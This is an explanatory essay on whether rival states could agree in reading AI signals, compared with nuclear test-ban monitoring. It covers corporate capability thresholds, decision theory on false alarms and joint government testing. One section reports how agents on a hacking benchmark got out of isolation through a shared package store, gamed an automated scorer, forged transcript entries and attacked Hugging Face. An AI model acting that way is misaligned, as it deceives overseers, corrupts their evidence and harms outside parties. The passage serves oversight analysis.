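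AI companies hold the missing data on AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes related measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

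Some of this evidence may be hard to share. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence from the public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. A monitoring body could see the full evidence in confidence, but rival states would then have to trust its summary. METR also reports that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who have seen the data, are unsure how to interpret it.

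## Why experts disagree about which thresholds mark danger

Even if two governments agreed on exactly what a model can do, they would still have to decide how much capability is too much. AI companies already make this decision about their own models, and they have set different thresholds and changed them. Better evidence would settle only part of the disagreement, because the rest depends on how much each party fears a missed danger compared with a false alarm.

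### Compute, capability and risk

A *compute threshold*, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, applies to the size of a training run. A *capability threshold* applies to what the finished model can do, such as break into well-defended computers unaided. A *risk threshold* applies to the harm people expect from the model, counting both the likelihood and severity of that harm.

Risk can change while capability stays the same. A model that can help design a virus poses little risk of misuse if a few vetted scientists run it on a sealed computer, and much more if anyone can download it. A risk threshold comes closest to what a treaty is meant to control, but applying one requires forecasting how people will behave as well as testing the model.

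OpenAI has changed what its thresholds measure. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the replacement, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI classifies models by capability and then judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely, so two reviewers could agree about a model and its safeguards and still disagree about whether a one in 1,000 chance of severe harm each year is small enough.

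OpenAI also has a second set of rules, written to meet Californian and European law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two sets may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the second depends on compute thresholds.

### Where three companies drew their lines

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a *Critical* one creates an unprecedented kind of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set their own levels. The table paraphrases all three as they stood in spring 2025.

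| Level | Biology | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Is worth a good mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat with no human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |
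| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | No formal level | Automates an entry-level researcher's work; at the next level, fits two years of progress into one |
| Google DeepMind | Significantly helps an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties | Cuts the cost of a major attack about tenfold | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or automates the work of any AI research team |

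The three companies agreed most on biology, where all asked whether a model helps people who lack expertise or resources. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021 and defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues instead compared AI with the internet of 2025, and its participants had little or no laboratory experience. Even a clear result would therefore not have shown whether a model had reached OpenAI's High level.

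For AI research, Anthropic's upper level required the pace of progress to double, while OpenAI's Critical level required it to become five times as fast. METR judged overall that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which would put the company near its own upper level and far from OpenAI's Critical level. This comparison is loose because the baselines differ. Anthropic's was the average pace from 2018 to 2024, OpenAI's was the pace in 2024, and METR's was the pace just before October 2025.

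Companies can also move or remove a threshold when nothing about the models has changed. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, and the 2025 version dropped the lower two because they played no part in OpenAI's decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which had its own Critical level in 2023, because persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz finds this reason unconvincing and wants OpenAI to at least keep studying persuasion under the framework.

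OpenAI's revised framework tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, including that testers can measure it and that the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public debate might be serious and still not meet the condition about harm. OpenAI may have good reasons for its conditions, but someone who cares more about that kind of damage would choose different ones and therefore track different capabilities.

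### What "cannot rule out" meant for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the conclusion rested on preliminary tests and expert assessments. The company tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

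A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger because nobody could show that the model was safe. The test ban's Data Centre likewise keeps an event in its bulletin until the data are inconsistent with an explosion.

OpenAI applies a similar rule to individual alarms during training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors for models trying to cross a critical security boundary. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

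The Data Centre's rule allows for 1.96 standard errors, but OpenAI's announcement gave no such number. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to nearly every model, because one tester's failure to bring out an ability never proves that a better tester would also fail. The 2025 framework itself treats the result of any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. In practice, the phrase must mean that the chance of Critical capability had become too large to ignore, and two companies with the same test results could disagree about how large a chance that is.

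By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, the model discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

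A strict reader could doubt that this evidence meets the definition, which requires the model to exploit flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and to do so "without human intervention". The published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which may not count as many. OpenAI's own summary also replaces "without human intervention" with the weaker "without a person guiding each step". A more cautious reader could reply that a model able to break these systems can probably break others, and that waiting for more examples would be reckless. The cautious reading seems wiser for a company deciding how carefully to handle its own model, but it would be harder to defend as proof that another country had broken a treaty.

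At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this was a halt depends on when the suspicion became a finding and when the new controls became adequate, and OpenAI made both judgments. Under the framework, a group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision, but no outside government has a vote.

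### Weighing false alarms against misses

OpenAI reported that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitored. It also expected the safeguards on the released model to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks. Much of this expense and disruption would have been unnecessary if Astra had been less capable than the tests suggested, but ignoring a real danger might have harmed people outside the company.

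Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgments. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

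A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Sounding the alarm is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Staying silent is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Sounding the alarm is cheaper when

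pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose analysts from two states agree that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. One state thinks missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it would be 9 times as bad.

| Cost of a miss | Sounds the alarm above | Expected cost of alarm at p = 0.05 | Expected cost of silence at p = 0.05 | Decision |
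|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 99F | 0.01 | 0.95F | 4.95F | Alarm |
| M = 9F | 0.10 | 0.95F | 0.45F | Silence |

The two states have read the data identically and reached opposite decisions, and neither has made an error in reasoning.

The calculation assumes that an alarm prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *s*, the threshold becomes F/(F + sM). If a state with M = 99F expected to prevent only a tenth of the harm, because other countries would build the same model anyway, its threshold would be about 9 per cent and it would not raise an alarm at 5 per cent. A related provision in OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

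F also depends on whose model has to stop. A state loses time and money when an alarm halts its own training run, but it loses much less when the alarm halts a rival's run, and may even benefit. Suppose the state with M = 9F treats a false alarm about a rival's model as a tenth as harmful as one about its own. Its threshold for the rival's model falls from 0.10 to about 0.011. At a probability of danger of 0.05, it would sound the alarm about the rival's model but not about an identical model of its own.

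The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lead to ineffective or unnecessary rules, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The formula shows which two risks a government has to compare, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

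The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by arguing that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He added that scientists couldn't choose a single correct standard of proof anyway, because people may use the same claim for many purposes, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others.

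On this view, a monitoring body should report that a model has, for example, a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and each state should apply its own threshold. The Data Centre similarly supplies measurements with their uncertainties and leaves final judgments to states. Reporting a probability would improve on the phrase "cannot rule out", which hides both the probability and the standard applied to it.

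Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He thought that a scientist who announces a probability of 5 per cent has to accept that 5 per cent is the right figure, which is another decision on incomplete evidence. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about that confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000, pointing out that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion, including how to classify their observations. One of her examples was a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a carcinogen has reason to call a borderline slide a tumour, while one who fears needless regulation has reason not to. Any probability later calculated from the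 slides already reflects those choices.

AI testers also have to judge borderline cases. METR's reviewers decide whether a suspicious run counts as cheating, and their decisions affect the AI model's score and any probability based on it. Similarly, Anderson and Selby's p-value for North Korea's 2009 test depended on how much model error they chose to allow for. Rival states could agree on such choices in advance, which would keep either side from adjusting them in its own favour case by case. But the agreed procedure would still favour one kind of mistake over the other, and the states would have to negotiate by how much.

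Experts also have no established way to calculate the probability that Astra is Critical. Seismologists can estimate how often explosions look like earthquakes because they have records of many known explosions, but nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous or safe.

### What the experts disagree about

Some disagreements are about facts. An analyst who has seen only Astra's score on known flaws will be less worried than one who has watched it take over an operating system. Showing both analysts the same tests would bring their views closer.

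Other disagreements come from different beliefs about what a capability would lead to. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among the specialists and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Even if both groups weighed the harms of acting and not acting the same way, and so agreed to act above 1 per cent, they could still disagree about whether to act. The forecasts covered the period to 2100 rather than a single model, but the same difference in beliefs would affect how the groups judged each new model.

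The institute then ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, 11 were concerned about AI and 11 were sceptical of the danger. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, so they differed mainly over what would follow.

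They also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even an answer to that would have reduced the disagreement only slightly. This is discouraging for a monitoring body, because its evaluations would be designed to produce such findings. Still, the group had only 22 people and met before AI agents had attacked any real company.

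Forecasters who share most of their assumptions can also disagree. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI rapidly automating its own development. The project's members did not agree on when this would happen, and some expected it later than the scenario shows. Small differences in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research compound into differences of years in the forecasts.

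Disagreements about definitions can look like disagreements about facts. Two experts who argue over whether Astra is Critical may agree on everything it did in the tests and differ only on what counts as "many" systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and warns that AI could massively help human attackers before it can automate their work. On that view, an accurate finding that a model is below High would offer little reassurance.

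Disagreements over values remain even when experts agree on the facts, causal models and definitions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed AI legislation in November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one proposal would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He opposes a complete stop, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply that the United States "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

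In the formula's terms, Amodei counts lost benefits and a lost lead over rivals as large downsides of stopping, and Casar evidently gives them less weight. But their disagreement is only partly about values, because Amodei also believes that developers can make powerful AI safe, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. New evidence could therefore change his position, though he might require more of it than Casar would.

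### A limit on prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another kind of threshold in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would not pass a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

The figure he reports is *log-perplexity*, which is the loss from the scaling laws under another name:

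L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the usual natural logarithm, e^(−L) is the probability the model typically gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
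| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The measure improves smoothly, and nothing in the middle column shows where a new ability will appear. Pachocki acknowledges that researchers could not predict which abilities would come at which level. He extrapolates from recent progress to expect more abilities at 0.70 to 0.68, so a limit there would reflect caution about the unknown rather than a known danger.

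In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the data but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A perplexity limit that permitted GPT-4 might therefore have permitted a far more capable model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, still calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on.

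States would need a common test text to compare results, because OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code and other companies use different data. With such a text and a way to keep it out of training, rival analysts could probably agree on a model's perplexity, but they would have much less reason to agree on the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

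### How negotiators arrived at 150 kilotons

Political leaders also chose the limit on nuclear tests. American and Soviet delegations drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in 1974, finishing the text in about three weeks but leaving the yield limit blank. Soviet agencies had wanted a quota that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at smaller sizes. The Americans would not discuss such figures, and a quota would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, so the delegations left a single limit for Nixon and Brezhnev to set.

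William Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, described the bargaining ten years later at an American embassy reception in Moscow. By his account, the US military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that was too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was also too high, and at the summit Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev discussed it with two colleagues outside the room, then accepted. Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. Nobody in this story argues that explosions become dangerous at 150 kilotons, though the story is second-hand and its last detail came from a Soviet interpreter.

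Both sides gave up fairly little by accepting the limit, because they had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. Countries and companies that plan to build larger models would give up much more under a cap on AI training.

An arbitrary threshold can still work if everyone can tell which side of it an event falls on. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton bomb is hardly more dangerous than a 149-kiloton one. Because both governments knew what a kiloton was, they could later argue about whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit without disputing what the limit meant. An AI treaty could also set an arbitrary limit on training compute or perplexity, and its meaning could be nearly as clear. But a capability such as automating cyberattacks has no unit in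 which to set a limit.

Physics sets some thresholds, and negotiators cannot change them. For example, a lump of plutonium of a given shape and density has a *critical mass*, above which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. OpenAI's staff wrote the definition of its "Critical" threshold and can revise it, although the word may suggest a physical boundary. The closest candidate for such a boundary in AI is the point at which improvements in AI research begin to sustain themselves. If researchers could locate it, rival states would have at least one threshold that neither had chosen to suit itself, though they would still have to decide how close to it was too close. For now, Cunningham and colleagues disagree widely with Naam about how far away it is.

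## The argument that AI signals cannot be read neutrally, premise by premise

Rival states could disagree about the size of a training run, its purpose, a model's score, what the score shows and how much capability is too much. To conclude that they could never read AI signals neutrally, one has to show that the causes of these disagreements are permanent. The argument has four premises:

1. Analysts with opposed interests can read a signal alike only if five conditions hold. What the treaty forbids stays fixed; a causal law links the signal to it; analysts have calibrated that link on known cases; the signal comes from a source that the monitored party doesn't control; and everyone has agreed on a rule for interpreting it.
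2. Test-ban data largely meet these conditions.
3. AI signals do not.
4. Nobody can change that.

The conclusion would follow without the premise about test-ban data. That premise is there to answer the objection that the five conditions are too strict for any monitoring data to meet.

### Whether a neutral reading needs all five conditions

The history of the test ban supports the five conditions, because readings diverged in two cases where a condition was missing. American officials and seismologists disagreed about Soviet yields because nobody had calibrated the conversion formula for the rock in Kazakhstan. Analysts cannot settle what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020, partly because the agreed screening rule does not cover events that small.

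But an agreed rule can produce a common reading without the other four conditions. Suppose states agreed to treat any model that scored above 80 per cent on a certain test as dangerous, and could all watch the test. Their analysts would classify every model the same way, even if the test measured nothing important. The source also doesn't have to be independent at the outset, since nuclear inspectors start from accounts that the inspected state supplies.

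The premise is therefore too strong. The other conditions matter because they give a state a reason to accept the rule, and to keep accepting it after an unwelcome result. A government whose model scored 81 per cent could call the test meaningless, and without a causal law or known cases, nobody could show that the government was wrong. With the premise corrected, the argument gives a reason to expect that rivals will read AI signals differently, but it no longer proves that they must.

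### How far test-ban data meet the conditions

Test-ban data have the advantage that seismic waves cross borders without anyone's consent. Waves from the North Korean test of May 2009 reached 59 of the network's stations, so a government could not have kept the explosion out of the record by switching off the stations on its own soil. Wind also carries xenon across borders if the gas escapes from the rock.

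A state that tests in secret still has some control over the signal, because it can muffle a small explosion in a cavity, and only that state knows by how much. The claim that test-ban data meet the five conditions holds for explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, which the network can identify, but is weaker for smaller ones. Comparing AI only with large nuclear tests exaggerates the contrast, because the dispute over Lop Nur has much in common with a dispute over an AI model.

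### What outsiders can learn about AI alone

A training run leaves few traces outside the data centre. Satellite images can show the size of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Trade records suggest how many chips have entered a country, though they miss smuggled ones. Outsiders can use a site's power supply equipment to estimate how much electricity it could draw, but the meter readings belong to the site's owner or the grid operator.

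Suppose a satellite image shows a site equipped for 100 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can hold about 71,000 chips. If they are H100s running at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, 90 days of training would use between 1.1 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But the site may be half empty, or may spend all 90 days on inference, so the actual training compute could be anywhere from zero to the higher figure. The image gives rival analysts only a rough upper limit on compute, which is weak evidence of capability.

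Written sources provide some additional evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a public version for AI and notes that building it wouldn't require permission from any state or developer. However, the entries most directly relevant to capability, such as release announcements and corporate disclosures, would come from the developers.

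Released models are an exception. Anyone can test a model that a company sells to the public, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, a rival laboratory can run it on its own computers with any harness it likes. That evidence is about as independent as a seismogram recorded abroad. But a monitoring body would worry most about models that nobody outside the company can use. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an internal OpenAI model that was never meant for release.

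That attack also shows that an outsider can sometimes record a signal without the developer's help. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's records are AI's closest equivalent to a seismometer across the border, but they recorded an attack rather than a model's capabilities, and only after the harm had begun.

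For everything else, a monitoring body would depend on the developer for internal test scores, training logs and compute records.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared store of software packages.

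In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two reports offer a rare chance to check whether separate readers of overlapping records reach the same conclusions. They aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew on METR's findings, though METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

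| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents communicate? | Through the names of directories in the package store | The same way; about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Which models took part? | An internal research model, which drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95 and 5 per cent of the agents |
| What led agents to the message board? | Very hard or impossible tasks and long working times | Usually an impossible task |
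| Whom did they try to deceive? | Automated graders, with little sign of attempts to thwart humans | The automated scorer, in every case the investigators saw |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

The reports agree about the events and even about whom the agents wanted to deceive. They differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

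One of OpenAI's figures fits both explanations. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) presents this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hard tasks. Yet an agent with an impossible task has as much reason to trick the scorer as to look for a solution. Agents whose tasks took longer also had more time to find the board.

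METR has better evidence about the attack itself. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained through a flaw other than the specified one. They had no way to make a cheat look legitimate, and they hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's explanation better fits the first day, when agents asked on the board for public material about the tests. Different agents may also have had different motives.

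A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation would hide the answers more carefully and remove impossible tasks. But if METR's explanation is right, the agents were looking for a general way to falsify automated scores, which would be a problem for any monitoring body that relied on such scores.

Both explanations rest largely on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reflect what actually drives a model. Outsiders can read very little of it. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages, and OpenAI allowed 30 to appear word for word in the public version. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including essentially none of this reasoning.

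OpenAI controlled the investigation in other ways too. It set the dates, supplied the records and could remove non-public information. METR had to leave out the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, which began in May, and how they later broke into OpenAI's own systems. METR found OpenAI forthcoming and says the redactions left out nothing important, except where the report notes it. But METR also admits that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

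METR checked whether its records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The check would reveal missing transcripts, but not if those agents' messages were missing too.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The ones METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. Test-ban analysts, by contrast, can read a seismogram without the suspected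 state's help. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but were not confident that they would have.

Full access did not guarantee that OpenAI staff would read the signals correctly either. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff traced an alert to agents using the package store as a message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

People who agreed on what happened disagreed about how much it mattered. OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" resulting from a rare combination of circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

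OpenAI, METR and Redwood all want AI to be safe, and METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies, so their interests conflict much less than those of rival states. Their agreement about what happened is therefore modest evidence that rival states could agree on such facts. They still disagreed about motive, which suggests that rival states would find it even harder to agree on that.

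### Joint testing by government institutes

Seismologists used known explosions to calibrate their formulas. The closest parallel in AI is a series of joint tests by an international network of government institutes, a network founded in November 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

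The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first exercise that same month. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes it as a proof of concept. The institutes chose an openly available model from Meta's Llama family so that each could run it without asking Meta for access. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested models in several languages. Automated grading made the results look fairly similar across languages, but human experts who checked the answers found errors in the grading, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

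*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. It took place in July 2025 and dealt with agents. For the cybersecurity part, British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks. They started from a common baseline of the same tools, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

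The choice of tasks mattered most. With the standard instructions, model E solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in the Intercode set and 10.5 per cent in the harder Cybench set. Model F solved 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. Most other settings mattered little, which somewhat surprised the testers. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect overall. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered E's success rate but not F's. E reached the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped.

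These results count against the claim that AI scores are too sensitive for rivals to agree on. Testers who start from the same baseline and use the same tasks can apparently tolerate small differences in their other settings. But the changes were mild. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, Python stayed on the machine, and the models soon ran it another way. Seah and colleagues recommend testing more disruptive changes. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3, made far more difference than any of these changes.

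The institutes divided the settings among themselves, so the exercise mainly measured the effect of the settings and was less informative about how much independent teams would disagree if each designed its own test. The exercise's other part, on fraud and leaks of private information, shows where such disagreements might begin. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. One tester could consider this ordinary medical practice and another a leak, so whether the agent passed would depend on the tester. They recommend settling such cases before the test starts.

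The joint tests are more like the agreed formula for seismic magnitude than like the joint explosions of 1988, which supplied a measured yield. The institutes learned how to get the same score, which improves reliability, but they had no measurement of capability to compare it with, so they did not learn whether it was right.

As a partial substitute, developers could train a model to have a particular skill, hide it, and see whether testers in other countries found it. The testers would then know that the model had at least that skill, and could work out how often their methods missed something. They still wouldn't know everything else the model could do.

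Calibration also lasts longer in seismology than in AI. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs about as much of a P wave today as it did in 1988, so a correction measured once remains useful. AI models change while the network is still writing guidance on how to test them. It finished its first guidance on testing in July 2026, 20 months after its first exercise, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and at least three successors. Its guidance on agents is still to come.

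Neither China nor Russia belongs to the network, which limits what it can show about neutrality. National interests play a part even within this mostly friendly group. In February 2026, the American institute announced through its parent agency, NIST, that it would continue "to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, along with sound measurement science (NIST, 2026). The Canadian institute favours openness about how evaluators test but would withhold sensitive material, such as tasks involving biological weapons or hacking. That is prudent, but a rival state would want to see those tasks before it accepted the results.

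### Combining many weak indicators

Even if no single AI signal is decisive, several together might be. The IAEA combines evidence in this way. According to Krawec, it compares a state's declarations, inspectors' findings and information from other sources, including open publications and other governments. About once a year, it judges whether the state is meeting its obligations.

The method became stronger after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker reports that its strongest later version has had no known major failures. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because it would not include undiscovered violations.

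Suppose a government combines several independent indicators, each four times as likely to appear if a state is cheating as if it is not. Each one that appears multiplies the odds of cheating by four. The table follows two governments, one that starts out trusting the state and one that starts out suspicious.

| Independent indicators observed | Trusting government | Suspicious government |
|---|---|---|
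| None | 1% | 20% |
| One | 4% | 50% |
| Three | 39% | 94% |
| Six | 98% | 99.9% |

The governments disagree widely when they have one indicator but nearly agree when they have six, although neither has changed how it judges evidence. This is the best reason to think rivals could overcome their opposed suspicions of each other.

The result depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy for AI. The first is that the indicators are independent. If all six come from the developer's own records, one false set of records could explain them all, and together they may provide little more evidence than a single indicator. The second is that the governments agree that each indicator multiplies the odds by four. To estimate that number, they need known cases of cheating and of compliance, so the calibration problem arises again.

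The IAEA has firmer evidence because uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, so inspectors can measure them and check the totals. Krawec suggests that an AI body could ask for a list of all the hardware in each data centre. She considers this the least feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, because it needs an international body with the power to demand the list. She considers the public database the most feasible, but it would provide much weaker evidence.

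Combining indicators would work best for finding secret data centres. Satellite images, chip sales and a whistleblower's report are largely independent, and each makes a hidden site more likely. Combining indicators would work less well for assessing capability, because most indicators there come from the developer.

### Whether the missing conditions can be supplied

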